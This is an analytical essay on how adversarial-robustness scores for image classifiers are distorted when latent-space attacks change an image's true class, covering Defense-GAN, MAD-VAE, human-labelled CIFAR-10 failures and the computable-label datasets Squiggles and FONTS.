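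That work has no experiments on images, and its assumption of wide gaps is doubtful for handwriting, since some people write a 4 with an almost closed top. But an attacker can reach in-between images whether or not the assumption holds. A good generator will reproduce digits halfway between 4 and 9 if real handwriting includes them, and if it doesn't, the theorem implies that the generator will still produce them as bridges between the two classes.

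Separate normal distributions make codes between two clusters unlikely to be drawn at random, but a latent-space attack searches for codes instead. The formula used against Defense-GAN limits the distance between images but not how unlikely the code may be. The search can therefore reach the codes between clusters, which the generator still turns into pictures.

### The MAD-VAE experiment

Morlock and Wang designed MAD-VAE to respect the boundaries between classes, partly in response to the theorem by Jang and colleagues. It adds extra terms to the training loss of Defense-VAE and comes in three variants. The classification variant passes every decoded image to a fixed classifier and penalises the VAE when the label is wrong. The proximity-and-distance variant learns a central code for each digit, then pulls that digit's codes towards it and pushes them away from the other nine centres. The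 combined variant does both.

They trained on images from three pixel-space attacks and tested on six, including projected gradient descent (PGD). Then they ran the Overpowered Attack, using code based largely on Jalal and colleagues' code. They evidently used the version designed for Defense-GAN, since they varied the noise length and started from MNIST digits. They report two accuracy figures. The pooled figure is the accuracy over all attacked images from all noise settings. The strict figure, which follows Jalal and colleagues, counts a digit as correct only if the classifier got it right at every setting.

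| VAE in front of the classifier | PGD | Overpowered Attack, pooled | Overpowered Attack, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VAE, not trained as a defence | – | 30.8% | 19.9% |
| Plain Defense-VAE | 97.3% | 44.4% | 33.5% |
| MAD-VAE, classification | 98.8% | 38.6% | 27.3% |
| MAD-VAE, proximity and distance | 98.3% | 43.5% | 32.9% |
| MAD-VAE, combined | 98.8% | 38.9% | 28.4% |

All three variants beat plain Defense-VAE under each of the six pixel-space attacks but did worse than it under the latent-space attack, which Morlock and Wang found startling. They plotted the latent codes before and after the attack and saw that it had moved codes out of their own clusters towards other digits. They concluded that the decoded pictures had become more like those other digits. They suggest that tidier clusters in the latent space might make this easier, which would explain why the plain model did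 better under this attack, but they call this "pure conjecture".

They therefore argue that a limit on ℓ2 distance, which makes sense for noise on pixels, fails for latent-space attacks because ℓ2 is a poor measure of how different two pictures look. They write that the attacked image is often "perceptually of a different class", and call this class transmutation. If so, the usual score does not measure a defence's accuracy, and the lower figures for MAD-VAE may partly reflect more changed digits. They suggest a tighter ℓ2 limit or another measure of distance, but leave the problem open.

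Their evidence for "often" is thin. They show one original image and its attacked version, at an ℓ2 distance of 3.82. They say that many more such pairs exist but don't count them, and nobody labelled the attacked images. They also don't state the distance limit they used, although code taken from Jalal and colleagues would suggest about 4.0, just above the distance in their example. The pair shows that the attack can change a digit, but not whether it did so in 2% of the attacked images or in half of them.

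### How much an ℓ2 distance of 4 allows

The size of the budget gives some independent support to the objection. Whether a limit of 0.0051 per pixel really comes to about 4 in total depends on how one averages over pixels. Athalye and colleagues describe their measure as a root-mean-square distance normalised by the number of pixels, which a reader could take in two ways. If the ℓ2 norm is divided by the square root of 784, which is 28, the limit is 0.14 in total. If it is divided by 784, the limit is

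0.0051 × 784 ≈ 4.0.

Their appendix shows that the total distance is divided by 784, because it gives the same distance as 1.45 in total and 0.0019 per pixel. Jalal and colleagues include the 784 in their constraint.

For comparison, *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) measured how far apart digits of different classes are, using 10,000 MNIST images with pixel values between 0 and 1. The smallest ℓ2 distance it reports between classes is 3.03, and the largest is 10.18. The table lists these with the other distances.

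| ℓ2 distance | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | Budget at which Jalal and colleagues trained and first tested their own classifier |
| 2.1 | Average that Athalye and colleagues needed against an idealised Defense-GAN |
| 2.5 | Larger budget at which Jalal and colleagues tested their own classifier |
| 3.03 | Smallest distance between MNIST images of different classes |
| 3.82 | The example pair of Morlock and Wang |
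| 4.0 | Budget of Jalal and colleagues against Defense-GAN |

With a budget of 1.5, an attacked digit always stays closer to its original than to any image of another class in that sample. It moves at most 1.5 from the original, which is at least 3.03 from every image of another class, so the attacked digit is still at least 1.53 from all of them. A budget of 2.5 doesn't guarantee this. With a budget of 4.0, the attacker could replace at least one digit in the sample with a real digit of another class.

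An attacker doesn't need to go that far, because the picture changes class before that point. Tramèr and colleagues turned a 3 into a 5 by altering 20 pixels, a change with an ℓ2 distance of at most √20, or about 4.5.

This arithmetic doesn't show how often the attack changes a digit's class. The figure of 3.03 is for the closest classes in the sample, and many digits must be much further from any other class. Turning a 0 into a 1 takes a larger change than turning a 4 into a 9. The arithmetic does show that the budget leaves room for changes of class, and that budgets of 1.5 and 2.5 leave much less. The 3% for Defense-GAN is therefore not comparable with the 96.3% and 95.2% that Jalal and colleagues report for their own classifier at those smaller budgets. Those two tests also differed in using a pixel-space attack.

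### The case for the 3% figure

In fairness to Jalal and colleagues, they followed the rules of the field. They perturbed real test digits and kept within a budget that other researchers had already published. After those researchers' own attack left Defense-GAN at 55% accuracy, one of them, Nicholas Carlini, publicly challenged others to defeat it fully. Jalal and colleagues describe the 0.0051 reported for the earlier attack as the average distance, while Athalye and colleagues describe it as the maximum among successful attacks. Under either reading, the new attack's budget was no larger.

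At the same ℓ2 distance, a latent-space attack can be more likely than pixel noise to change the true class of an image. Noise with an ℓ2 distance of 4.0, spread evenly over 784 pixels, changes each pixel by about 0.14 and leaves most digits easy to read. A latent-space attack can use the same distance to open a loop or extend a stroke. The gap between 55% and 3% therefore shows that the second attack was better at changing the defence's output, but not how much of the gap came from digits that had really changed.

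The broader conclusion that Defense-GAN can be broken is better supported and probably right. Athalye and colleagues defeated the idealised version on every image at an average distance of 2.1, well below 3.03. Some of those images may also have changed class, but it is hard to believe that all of them did. The 3% figure, however, is a poor measure of how weak the defence is.

### Attacks that aim at another class

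In the Overpowered Attack, a change of class is a side effect, but other attacks aim for one. In *Generating Out of Distribution Adversarial Attack using Latent Space Poisoning*, Upadhyay and Mukherjee (2020) take the class that a classifier ranks second most likely for an image and mix that class's typical latent codes into the image's own code. They say they aim to make the second class visible in the picture, or else just to change the prediction.

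On MNIST, the attack succeeded about half the time against the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, compared with 10.4% for a standard pixel-space attack. Accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50% as α, which appears to be the weight on the original code, went from 0.6 to 0. If so, the most successful attack decoded an image from a code that kept nothing of the original digit. Upadhyay and Mukherjee also say that stronger noise in latent space merely turns the image into a different, equally realistic one. They print human labels beside their example images, but they calculate the success rates from the classifier's predictions on the whole test set.

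In one of the two methods in *Generating Adversarial Attacks in the Latent Space*, Shukla and Banerjee (2023) use an autoencoder to turn each digit into a short code. When the codes are flattened to two dimensions, those of each class fill a region with a convex outline. The attack moves a code out of its own region, either towards the nearest edge or towards the centre of a target class, until the predicted label changes. One illustration shows an attack from 9 to 4. Shukla and Banerjee say the change leaves the look of the image intact, but moving a code towards the centre of the 4s should make the decoded image look increasingly like a 4. On MNIST, this method changed the label to the target in 32% of cases.

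Their main method reached 93%, but its classifier was trained together with the generator, and part of the classifier's training loss rewarded it for giving attacked images the target label. Two networks trained this way can learn to use a faint signal that people would ignore, so the images may keep their class more often than with the first method. Because of the joint training, the 93% is also weak evidence of how vulnerable an ordinary classifier is.

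Shukla and Banerjee checked the images with automatic similarity scores and no human labels. Their targeted attacks on MNIST had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 17.1. This ratio expresses the average squared pixel change on a logarithmic scale. By the usual definition, 17.1 corresponds to a typical change of 0.14 per pixel, or an ℓ2 distance of about 3.9 on a 28 by 28 digit, which is close to the limit used against Defense-GAN.

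On CIFAR-10, their first method changed the label 91.6% of the time. They called this high rate spurious because the decoded pictures were so poor that the classifier was bound to mislabel them. A clean picture of the wrong class inflates the rate just as much, but in their paper, published three years after MAD-VAE, they neither consider this possibility nor cite Morlock and Wang.

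## What the reported accuracy then means

Without human labels, we can't tell how many of the errors reported for a latent-space attack were real. We can still calculate the largest possible gap between the reported and true accuracy if a given share of the images changed class.

### What the score is made of

Suppose an attack turns 1,000 digits into 1,000 altered images, and people would say that 200 of these no longer show the original digit. Call this share s, so s = 0.2. Reported robust accuracy, R, is the share of all 1,000 images to which the classifier gives the original label. It has two parts:

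- k, the share of images that kept their class and that the classifier labels correctly
- a, the share of images that changed class but still get the old label.

So R = k + a. A further share, b, consists of images that changed class and that the classifier correctly assigns to their new class. True-label accuracy, T, is k + b, and because k = R − a,

T = R − a + b.

In words, true-label accuracy is the reported figure, minus the changed images on which the classifier keeps the old class, plus those on which it gives the new one. Valid-only accuracy, V, leaves the changed images out altogether:

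V = k / (1 − s) = (R − a) / (1 − s).

The classification variant of MAD-VAE has a pooled R of 0.386 under the Overpowered Attack. If the classifier assigns 150 of the 200 changed digits to their new class, 20 to their old class and 30 to some other class, then T is 0.386 − 0.020 + 0.150 = 51.6%, and V is (0.386 − 0.020) / 0.8 = 45.8%.

An attacked image that shows no digit has no correct label, so anyone computing T has to exclude such images. The formula for V still works as long as s includes them, since they have also lost their original class.

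### How wide the range is

Without labels nobody knows a, but it has limits. It cannot be larger than R or s. It also cannot be smaller than R + s − 1, because k is at most 1 − s. Putting these limits into the formula for V gives

max(0, (R − s)/(1 − s)) ≤ V ≤ min(1, R/(1 − s)).

For R = 0.386 and s = 0.2, valid-only accuracy lies between 23% and 48%. It is 23% if the classifier kept the old label on all 200 changed digits, since only 186 of its 386 "correct" answers were then for digits that had kept their class. It is 48% if all 386 were for such digits. True-label accuracy can vary even more, because the classifier can also be correct on changed images. As long as R + s is at most 1, true-label accuracy lies between max(0, R − s) and R + s.

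| Share of images that changed class | Valid-only accuracy if R = 38.6% | True-label accuracy if R = 38.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 35.4% to 40.6% | 33.6% to 43.6% |
| 10% | 31.8% to 42.9% | 28.6% to 48.6% |
| 20% | 23.3% to 48.3% | 18.6% to 58.6% |
| 40% | 0% to 64.3% | 0% to 78.6% |

The bound on V is an instance of a known result in statistics. The review *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) credits Horowitz and Manski (1995) with showing that one can bound a mean even when some of the data are contaminated, provided the probability of contamination is below one. *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (2017) explains Horowitz and Manski's related idea of a breakdown point, the largest contaminated share at which the data still rule out some values of the mean. For R = 38.6% the breakdown point is 61.4%, so if a larger share of the images changed class, valid-only accuracy could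 be anything from 0% to 100%.

The true value of V is probably nearer the top of its range. An attack pushes the classifier away from the old label, so if an image changed class and still gets the old label, the attack failed on it. That should be fairly rare if the classifier is accurate on ordinary digits, but it does happen. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) deliberately made large, visible changes to images without changing the classifier's answer. On CIFAR-10, the classifier still gave every image its original label, while a separate network, standing in for a human viewer, recognised only about 49% of them. A pilot with five people was consistent with this, and adversarial training did not reduce the attack's success. Because these images were designed to keep the old label, they show that a can be large but not how large it is in an ordinary latent-space attack.

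The size of b is harder to guess, and a second robust classifier is a poor way to estimate it. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) searched the latent space of a GAN for 1,008 images on which two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed. The four classifiers in the study predicted individual people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, about chance, while the majority choice of other people predicted them at least 85% of the time. Some of this follows from the design, because if people agree with one of two disagreeing classifiers, the other must be wrong. But the classifiers also did worse than people on images designed to make other pairs disagree, and so did 17 other robust networks. Computing true-label accuracy therefore requires labels from people.

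The two measures can also give very different accuracies for the same result. Jalal and colleagues reported 3% accuracy for Defense-GAN. If half of their attacked digits had changed class, valid-only accuracy would still be at most 6%, because the classifier would have misclassified nearly all the remaining digits too. True-label accuracy, however, could be as high as 53%. Someone could therefore use the same set of labels to defend the 3% figure or to dismiss it.

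### What class changes do to a ranking

Researchers mostly use these figures to compare defences, and a comparison can be wrong even if only a small share of images changed class. Morlock and Wang suggest that class changes may explain why the MAD-VAE variants scored below plain Defense-VAE's 44.43% under the Overpowered Attack. One can calculate how many images would have had to change class to produce that gap.

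Suppose that every image from the attack on plain Defense-VAE kept its class, and that a share s of the images from the attack on a MAD-VAE variant changed class and all counted as errors. If the variant's reported accuracy is R, its valid-only accuracy is R/(1 − s), which reaches 44.43% when s = 1 − R/0.4443. If the classifier also gave every changed image its new class, the variant's true-label accuracy is R + s, which reaches 44.43% at a smaller s. Nobody has labelled these images, so the values in the last two columns of the table are calculated from these assumptions.

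| MAD-VAE variant | Reported accuracy | Class-change share that closes the gap in valid-only accuracy | Class-change share that closes the gap in true-label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 38.60% | 13.1% | 5.8% |
| Combined | 38.85% | 12.6% | 5.6% |
| Proximity and distance | 43.45% | 2.2% | 1.0% |

A share of 13.1% is about one image in eight, and 2.2% is about one in 45. Both are plausible, because the distance budget is large enough to replace some digits with real digits of another class. Plain Defense-VAE's lead over the proximity-and-distance variant should be given no weight.

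Assuming that none of plain Defense-VAE's images changed class favours the defences it is compared with. If 20% of its images had also changed class, the classification variant would need 30.5% changed images to match its accuracy on valid images. If both defences had the same share of changed images, and all of these counted as errors, excluding them would raise both scores by the same factor and plain Defense-VAE would still lead. The order depends on the difference between the two shares, and plain Defense-VAE could just as well have had more changed images and a bigger real lead.

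The class-change share probably differs between these defences, because the Overpowered Attack searches the latent codes of each defence's own VAE. Each defence therefore faced different images from a different decoder, and a share measured on one is weak evidence about the others. Testing every defence on one common set of attacked images would remove this problem but create a worse one, because an attack built against one defence is often much weaker against another. A fair comparison of two defences requires labelling the attacked images of both.

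### A measured case on CIFAR-10

No such labels exist for MAD-VAE, but they do for a pixel-space attack on the best-known robustness benchmark. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer et al., 2024) describes a network trained on CIFAR-10 that scored 93.68% on clean images. It scored 73.71% under AutoAttack, the sequence of four attacks behind the RobustBench leaderboard, at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The researchers looked at all 2,629 of the 10,000 test images on which the network failed under attack.

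Three members of the research team labelled the 2,629 attacked images at home over several days, in batches of 100. For each image, they picked one of the ten classes and marked their confidence as low or high. They then labelled the clean versions. GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, was the fourth rater for the attacked images. An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one of the people gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 (27.7%) were invalid.

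In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people chose the same class, which was not the original label. Bartoldson and colleagues call these images deceptive, because they clearly show an object of another class, such as a horse that now looks like a dog. They call the rest ambiguous, because they show no clear object. About 284 images are deceptive, and they belong to b in the formula for true-label accuracy, since the network gave the class that people now see. If a is zero, adding them raises accuracy from 73.7% to 76.5%. Also removing the ambiguous images, which have no right answer, raises it to about 80.1%.

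They also estimated human accuracy on the benchmark. Assuming that people would correctly read all 7,371 images that the network got right, they put average human accuracy at 90.46%. They conclude that human performance also levels off near 90% and attribute the remaining error to images that the attack has made invalid.

The 90% needs some qualification. By their figures, the average person's accuracy on the 2,629 attacked images was about 64%, which they describe as 25% lower than on the clean versions. Clean accuracy was therefore about 85% or 89%, depending on whether the 25% is relative or in percentage points, so the raters misread 15% or 11% of these pictures before the attack. A third or more of the ten-point shortfall would probably exist without an attack, because CIFAR-10 photographs are only 32 pixels wide and these were among the harder ones.

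The human score also doesn't measure human robustness in the usual sense, as Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge, because AutoAttack altered the images to fool the network, not the raters. An attack on a different network would produce different images and a different human score. The score also comes from only three raters, all from the team that ran the study, although they shared a subset of the images in a public online quiz so that others could check.

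The rule for validity is lenient. If a picture were exactly halfway between a cat and a dog, and four raters each guessed at random between the two labels, at least two would choose the original label 69% of the time, and the picture would then count as valid. Requiring clear agreement would probably have raised the number of images that no longer clearly showed their class above 727.

The second argument for a limit near 90% comes from extrapolation. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on artificial CIFAR-10 images and fitted a formula for the loss under attack. For perfect artificial images, it is

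L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights in the network, D the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. As N and D grow, the first two terms vanish and only E remains. They found E = 0.48, which their conversion from loss to accuracy turns into about 90%. Reaching human performance this way would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of 2024.

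This is very close to the raters' 90.46%, but the agreement is partly luck. A second fitted formula gave E = 0.52, which the same conversion turns into about 87%. Both figures also come from extending a curve far beyond any network yet trained. They are consistent with a limit well below 100%, but are too uncertain to place it within a few points. The labelled images are better evidence because anyone can look at them.

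The network still ranks first on RobustBench, with 73.71%, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) also lists it first. A modified version, MeanSparse, scored 75.28% under the standard attack, but a stronger attack cut this to 73.10%. Better results may exist, since all 98 CIFAR-10 networks that *VanillaBench* (2026) took from the leaderboard for this budget date from 2018 to 2024. The network that led with 66.56% in the paper that introduced the leaderboard is now eleventh. It trails first place by just over seven points, about as much as the 727 invalid images account for.

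Later, informal evidence supports Bartoldson and colleagues' claim that a budget of 8/255 can change the class people see. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reran attacks on a defence after finding that earlier researchers had used much larger changes than they intended. With the limit enforced, the network and most human viewers classified an attacked picture of a house as a road, and one of a sea as a mountain. The viewers were a lecture audience choosing from a short list of classes, which made it easier to agree with the network. Even so, the two studies together make it hard to maintain that 8/255 never changes what people see.

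### Better defences have more invalid failures

The 27.7% is a share of one very robust network's failures, and it would be different for another network. Suppose the attacker can change the true class of a fixed share u of the images, and the classifier is marked wrong on each of them. If the reported accuracy is R, the classifier fails on 1 − R of all images, so u/(1 − R) of its failures are invalid. This share rises as the defence improves, because only the valid failures disappear. The table uses u = 7.27%, from the 727 images.

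| Reported robust accuracy | Share of all images scored as errors | Invalid share of those errors |
|---|---|---|
| 44.04% (the network of Mądry and colleagues on RobustBench) | 55.96% | 13% |
| 73.71% (the network of Bartoldson and colleagues) | 26.29% | 28% |
| 85% (hypothetical) | 15% | 48% |
| 92.73% (hypothetical) | 7.27% | 100% |

Only the second row is based on labelled images. The real increase is probably steeper, because u is unlikely to be the same for every network. An attack can fool a weak network with faint noise but has to alter the object to fool a robust one. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a finding by Gaziv and colleagues (2023) that images made to fool a network also fool people more easily if the network is robust.

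Invalid images could therefore matter little when most defences were weak and become a serious problem as defences improved. They also make improvements look smaller. If a new network raised the reported accuracy from 73.71% to 80%, with u unchanged, the usual error count would fall by 24%, but the number of valid errors would fall by 33%. In the last row, a classifier that agrees with people on every image scores 92.73%. Under these assumptions, a network can exceed that score only by giving the old label to images that people would no longer label that way.

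In latent space too, if a classifier always agrees with people, its reported accuracy depends only on how often the attack can change or destroy the image's class within its budget.

### Why discarding the invalid images isn't enough

One remedy, which Bartoldson and colleagues propose for CIFAR-10, is to have people label the attacked images and drop those that no longer show their original class. Removing the 727 such images leaves 9,273, of which the network got 7,371 right, so its accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%. This is an upper bound on accuracy on valid images, because nobody rated the 7,371 images that the network got right. If 200 of those had also lost their original class, the accuracy would be 79.04%, so the error is probably small.

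A bigger problem is that the search may have missed a valid adversarial image. The attack was not constrained to keep the class, and it stopped at an image that raised the loss. Another image within the budget may have still shown a horse and been misclassified by the network. Dropping the image that the attack found removes the case from the count, but the defence may well have a real weakness there.

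On the hypothetical path from a 4 to a 9, a search that continues to 0.70 ends with a clear 9. Raters will discard that image whether the classifier switches at 0.48, just before people do, or at 0.52, just after. The classifier has a weakness only in the first case, but nobody will learn this because the image is discarded in both.

If the attack on the CIFAR-10 network had been forced to keep the class, and had found a valid failure for each of the 727 images, accuracy would still be 73.71%. If it had found none, accuracy would be 80.98%. Reporting 79.49% amounts to assuming that the network would have withstood a valid attack on the 727 images as often as it did on the other 9,273. That is optimistic, since the attack had already changed the network's answer on all 727.

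*Lee Bounds for Random Objects* (2026) draws a similar distinction in statistics, between data in which contamination is independent of the quantity of interest and data in which the two may be correlated. If they are independent, the average over the clean data is also what the average over all the data would have been without contamination. With attacked images, the two are almost certainly correlated, because images that an attacker can easily change into another class are likely to be near a class boundary, where the classifier is also more likely to be wrong. Even perfect labels therefore give only the accuracy on the images that kept their original class under this particular attack.

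A fixed list of discarded images may also be wrong for other networks. Bartoldson and colleagues removed the 727 images from the benchmark's test set, but they had identified them by attacking their own network. An attack on another network may leave many of those 727 recognisable and make others unrecognisable. If everyone used the list, every network would be tested without 727 rather difficult images, whether or not the attack on it had made them invalid.

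The attack therefore has to run again with the class as a constraint. In latent space, this means

maximise L(f(G(z)), y) over z, subject to ‖G(z) − x‖ ≤ ε and o(G(z)) = y,

where o is again the class that people see. Bartoldson and colleagues reach the same conclusion for pixel-space attacks and call for attacks that produce only valid images. The extra condition takes options away from the attacker, so with a perfect search the new accuracy could never be lower than R. Valid-only accuracy can be lower, as the range of 23% to 48% for R = 38.6% showed, which is another sign that the two measure different things. Real searches are imperfect, and an attack that no longer spends its effort on changing the class might find valid failures that the old one missed. Accuracy could then fall below R.

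A partial solution that takes less work is to save the images produced during the search and show raters the first one that the classifier gets wrong. On the path where the classifier switches at 0.48, this would catch a valid adversarial example that raters would miss if they saw only the final image. If raters find that the class had already changed in the first misclassified image, a valid failure may still exist in a direction the search did not cover.

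Fully enforcing the condition requires evaluating o at every step. With 10,000 digits and 200 steps each, one run of the attack produces two million images, far too many for people to label.

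## Experiments in which the true class can be computed

A computer can label two million images if the process that generates them determines the class of each one. Researchers have built several data sets this way, so they can attack a classifier in latent space and then compute whether the attack changed the true class.

One of the simplest experiments is Adversarial Spheres, by Justin Gilmer and colleagues, which the essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes. Each input is a point on one of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3, in a high-dimensional space. The point's distance from the centre gives its class, so an attack that keeps the point on its own sphere cannot change the class. Gilmer and colleagues still found errors with such attacks. But people cannot see a point in such a space, so the experiment cannot test whether an attacked input still looks like the original.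 Kindermans and Staats therefore designed a task that has a computable label and that people can also do by eye (*When adversarial examples are excusable*, 2022).

### Curves that cross themselves

Their data set, Squiggles, contains grey pictures of single curves, 60 by 60 pixels in size. The classifier has to decide whether the curve crosses itself. In the main version, a code z of 1,200 numbers sets the heights, frequencies and starting points of 300 waves, and the sum of the waves gives a position in the plane for each value of t:

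Θ_z(t) = Σᵢ (aᵢ, bᵢ) · sin(ωᵢt + φᵢ), for t from −2 to 2.

The same code gives both the picture and the label.

1. Compute 100 points along the curve.
2. For the label, join the points in order with straight lines and check whether the resulting path crosses itself.
3. For the picture, scale and centre the points, then make each pixel brighter the closer it is to the nearest point.
4. Give the picture to the classifier.

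The calculations in steps 1, 3 and 4 are differentiable almost everywhere, so the classifier's loss has a gradient with respect to the code z, and projected gradient descent can adjust z as it would adjust pixels. The attack doesn't need a gradient for the label, which has no useful one because it jumps from one class to the other. Kindermans and Staats let the attack finish and then ran step 2 on the new code. The generator here is a fixed formula, so there is no error from a badly trained network.

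The computed label is exact for the code, but it matches the class people see only if the picture is clear enough. If two parts of the curve miss each other by less than a pixel, the rule gives "no crossing", while a person might see a crossing or be unable to tell.

Kindermans and Staats trained a common type of image network on 66 million curves without repeating any. It classified 98.75% of 98,304 new curves correctly. The task needs a lot of data. Accuracy was 89.35% with about 33,000 training curves and 97.95% with about two million.

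### Accuracy against the recomputed label

They attacked this network in latent space at nine sizes, where the size ε is the largest ℓ2 change allowed to the code. The sizes double from 0.01875 to 4.8. The attack took 100 steps of ε/25, enough to travel four times the allowed distance, so it could easily reach the limit.

The most effective attack size was 0.075, which reduced accuracy against the recomputed label to 94.8%. This is tiny compared with the code, whose 600 wave heights alone typically have an ℓ2 length of about 24. Larger attacks reduced accuracy less. This never happens with a pixel-space attack that searches perfectly, because a larger budget includes every image that a smaller one allows.

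The table shows why, using a hypothetical curve that starts with two strands a little way apart.

| Attack | What the picture shows | Recomputed label | Classifier's answer | Score with the recomputed label | Score with the old label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Strands apart | No crossing | No crossing | Correct | Correct |
| Small | Strands almost touching | No crossing | Crossing | Error | Error |
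| Large | Strands clearly crossing | Crossing | Crossing | Correct | Error |

An attack with a large enough budget continues past the true boundary, as on the hypothetical path from a 4 to a 9, and the classifier's new answer is then correct. Images farther past the boundary are easier to classify, so as the budget grows, accuracy against the recomputed label first falls and then rises. Against the old label, a large attack would count as just as successful as a small one.

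Kindermans and Staats plot the share of curves whose label stayed the same at each attack size, but they don't print the values. The share falls as the attack grows. One can still calculate how far the old label would have distorted the score for a given share of changes. If s is again the share of images that changed class, and a the part of it that still got the old label, the classifier gave the new label to the other s − a, because there are only two classes. The earlier formula linking true-label accuracy T to reported accuracy R then becomes

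R = T − s + 2a.

Every image counted in a is an error against the recomputed label, so a can be at most 5.2% when T is 94.8%. Accuracy against the old label would have been between 74.8% and 85.2% if 20% of the curves had changed class, and between 54.8% and 65.2% if 40% had. It would probably have been near the bottom of each range, because a is probably small. The standard procedure would have made a classifier that was right about nearly 95% of the attacked images look seriously weak.

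However, 94.8% probably overstates how well the network would do against an attack that had to keep the class. Some curves that produced a real error at size 0.0375 may have crossed the true boundary by size 0.075, where they count as correct. Counting a curve as a failure if any of the nine attacks produced a real error would give a lower accuracy, and checking the label at all 100 steps would lower it further. Checking every step would take about ten million labels for each attack size, which was feasible because the rule had already labelled 66 million curves for training.

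### The same network under a pixel-space attack

A pixel-space attack with an ℓ2 size of 0.15 reduced the same network's accuracy to 12.86%. Spread over 3,600 pixels, a change of that size is typically 0.0025 per pixel, less than one brightness step in an ordinary image file. The label rule doesn't apply to the attacked pictures because they no longer come from any code, so Kindermans and Staats kept the original labels. This is safe here because they found the change very hard to see.

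The attack sizes 0.075 and 0.15 cannot be compared, because 0.075 measures a change to the latent code and 0.15 measures a change to the pixels. Comparing the accuracies is still informative, because 94.8% was the lowest accuracy at any of the nine latent-space sizes, and 0.15 is small for a pixel-space attack.

Kindermans and Staats think that the pixel-space attack works by producing pictures that the formula cannot. To test this, they trained a network on curves with random noise added to every pixel. The noise had a typical ℓ2 length of 4.8, or 32 times the size of the attack, so the attacked pictures resembled some of the training pictures. They also repeated the experiments with pictures of 120 by 120 pixels.

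| Test | 60 by 60 pixels | 120 by 120 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no attack | 98.75% | 99.59% |
| Ordinary training, most effective latent-space attack | 94.8% | 98.62% |
| Noise training, pixel-space attack of size 0.15 | 92.84% | 96.50% |
| Noise training, pixel-space attack of size 0.30 | – | 88.52% |

Noise training removed most of the weakness. The larger pictures have four times as many pixels, so an attack of 0.30 changes each one about as much as an attack of 0.15 changes a small picture. When those two attacks are compared, the defence did slightly worse on the larger pictures (88.52%, against 92.84% on the small ones). Kindermans and Staats expect the defence to need more data as pictures get larger.

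### Distance to the true boundary as a measure of difficulty

A label rule also lets researchers estimate how close a picture is to changing class. Kindermans and Staats moved each code towards the other class at the same nine sizes and recomputed the label each time. They took the smallest size that changed the label as their estimate of the picture's distance to the true boundary. This estimate is an upper bound, because the boundary may be closer in a direction they didn't search.

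The search needs a classifier to guide it. Mistakes by the network under test could misdirect the search, so a second network, trained on curves from a different formula, guides it instead.

By this measure, about 6% of ordinary curves lay within 0.01875 of the boundary, compared with 53% of the curves that the network misclassified without any attack. A very small change would therefore have moved most of these misclassified curves into the other class. The most effective attack had a budget four times as large as this distance, so it probably changed the true labels of more than 6% of curves. If it had changed exactly 6%, and the classifier's prediction had changed to match each time, accuracy against the old labels would have been 88.8%.

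Errors under the latent-space attack were closer to the boundary than ordinary curves, but further from it than errors made without an attack. Kindermans and Staats call errors near the boundary excusable because people would find the same pictures hard. They based this on printed examples, not a study of human raters. The ordinary network's pixel-space errors were spread over near and distant curves in about the same proportions as the whole test set, so many were on pictures with an obvious answer. After noise training, the remaining pixel-space errors were mostly near the boundary.

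An excusable error counts as a full error in the 94.8% figure, even if the crossing is too small to see. Some of the 5.2% may therefore not be valid adversarial examples by human judgement. Kindermans and Staats also found a few errors relatively far from the boundary and accept these as truly adversarial.

### Letters that cannot change class

Stutz and colleagues built a data set called FONTS from the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts. They applied 112 random combinations of shift, slant, scaling and rotation to each letter in each font, which gave 1.12 million pictures of 28 by 28 pixels. Their published files include each picture's code, which records its letter, font and transformation.

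The attack changes only the transformation, so an A stays an A in the same font and nobody has to recompute the label. Stutz and colleagues limited the change in each number of the code to 0.3 and stopped the search as soon as the classifier's prediction changed. This avoids the overshoot that affected the larger attacks on Squiggles.

The computed label again differs slightly from what people see. The rotations go up to 90 degrees in either direction, and an H turned on its side looks like a capital I with serifs. Both letters are in the data set. If a classifier labels such a picture I, the output counts as an error, even though most people may also see an I.

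Stutz and colleagues trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 pictures and attacked each network. The more training pictures a network had, the fewer ordinary mistakes it made and the less often the latent-space attack succeeded. They concluded that latent-space attacks find ordinary generalisation errors, but more efficiently than random testing does. This fits the Squiggles results, where a network with very few ordinary errors was also hard to attack in latent space.

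By contrast, pixel-space attacks succeeded on roughly 60% to 100% of FONTS images, according to graphs in Stutz's doctoral thesis (2022). Except in networks with adversarial training, the rate hardly depended on the number of ordinary mistakes. For each attacked letter, Stutz and colleagues searched for the most similar picture that the true process could produce, and it was almost always the original. The attack had added a pattern that shifting, slanting, scaling or rotating the letter could not produce.

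### One generator per class, or one for all

Handwriting has no known formula, so Stutz and colleagues had to train generators for the digits of EMNIST, a larger relative of MNIST. They used VAE-GANs, which combine a VAE with the discriminator of a GAN. Each class had its own encoder and decoder. To attack a 5, they encoded it with the network trained on 5s and searched near the resulting code:

maximise L(f(G₅(z + ζ)), 5) over ζ, subject to ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ 0.3.

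They also kept each of the ten numbers in the code between −2 and 2, which ruled out unlikely codes. To keep the class fixed, they relied on their assumption that a generator trained only on 5s produces only 5s.

For comparison, they trained a single VAE-GAN on all the classes together. Its latent space contains paths from one digit to another, so they cut the attack limit to 0.1 to make changes of class less likely. Some of the attacked digits they printed had still changed class, but they did not count how many, either by eye or automatically.

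In Stutz's thesis, the graph for this attack plots success rate against test error on axes that run to only about 6%, so the attack seldom worked, even by the usual score. Its successes include the changed digits, so nobody knows what share of them were real errors. A small limit on the code makes class changes less common, but the score still includes those that occur.

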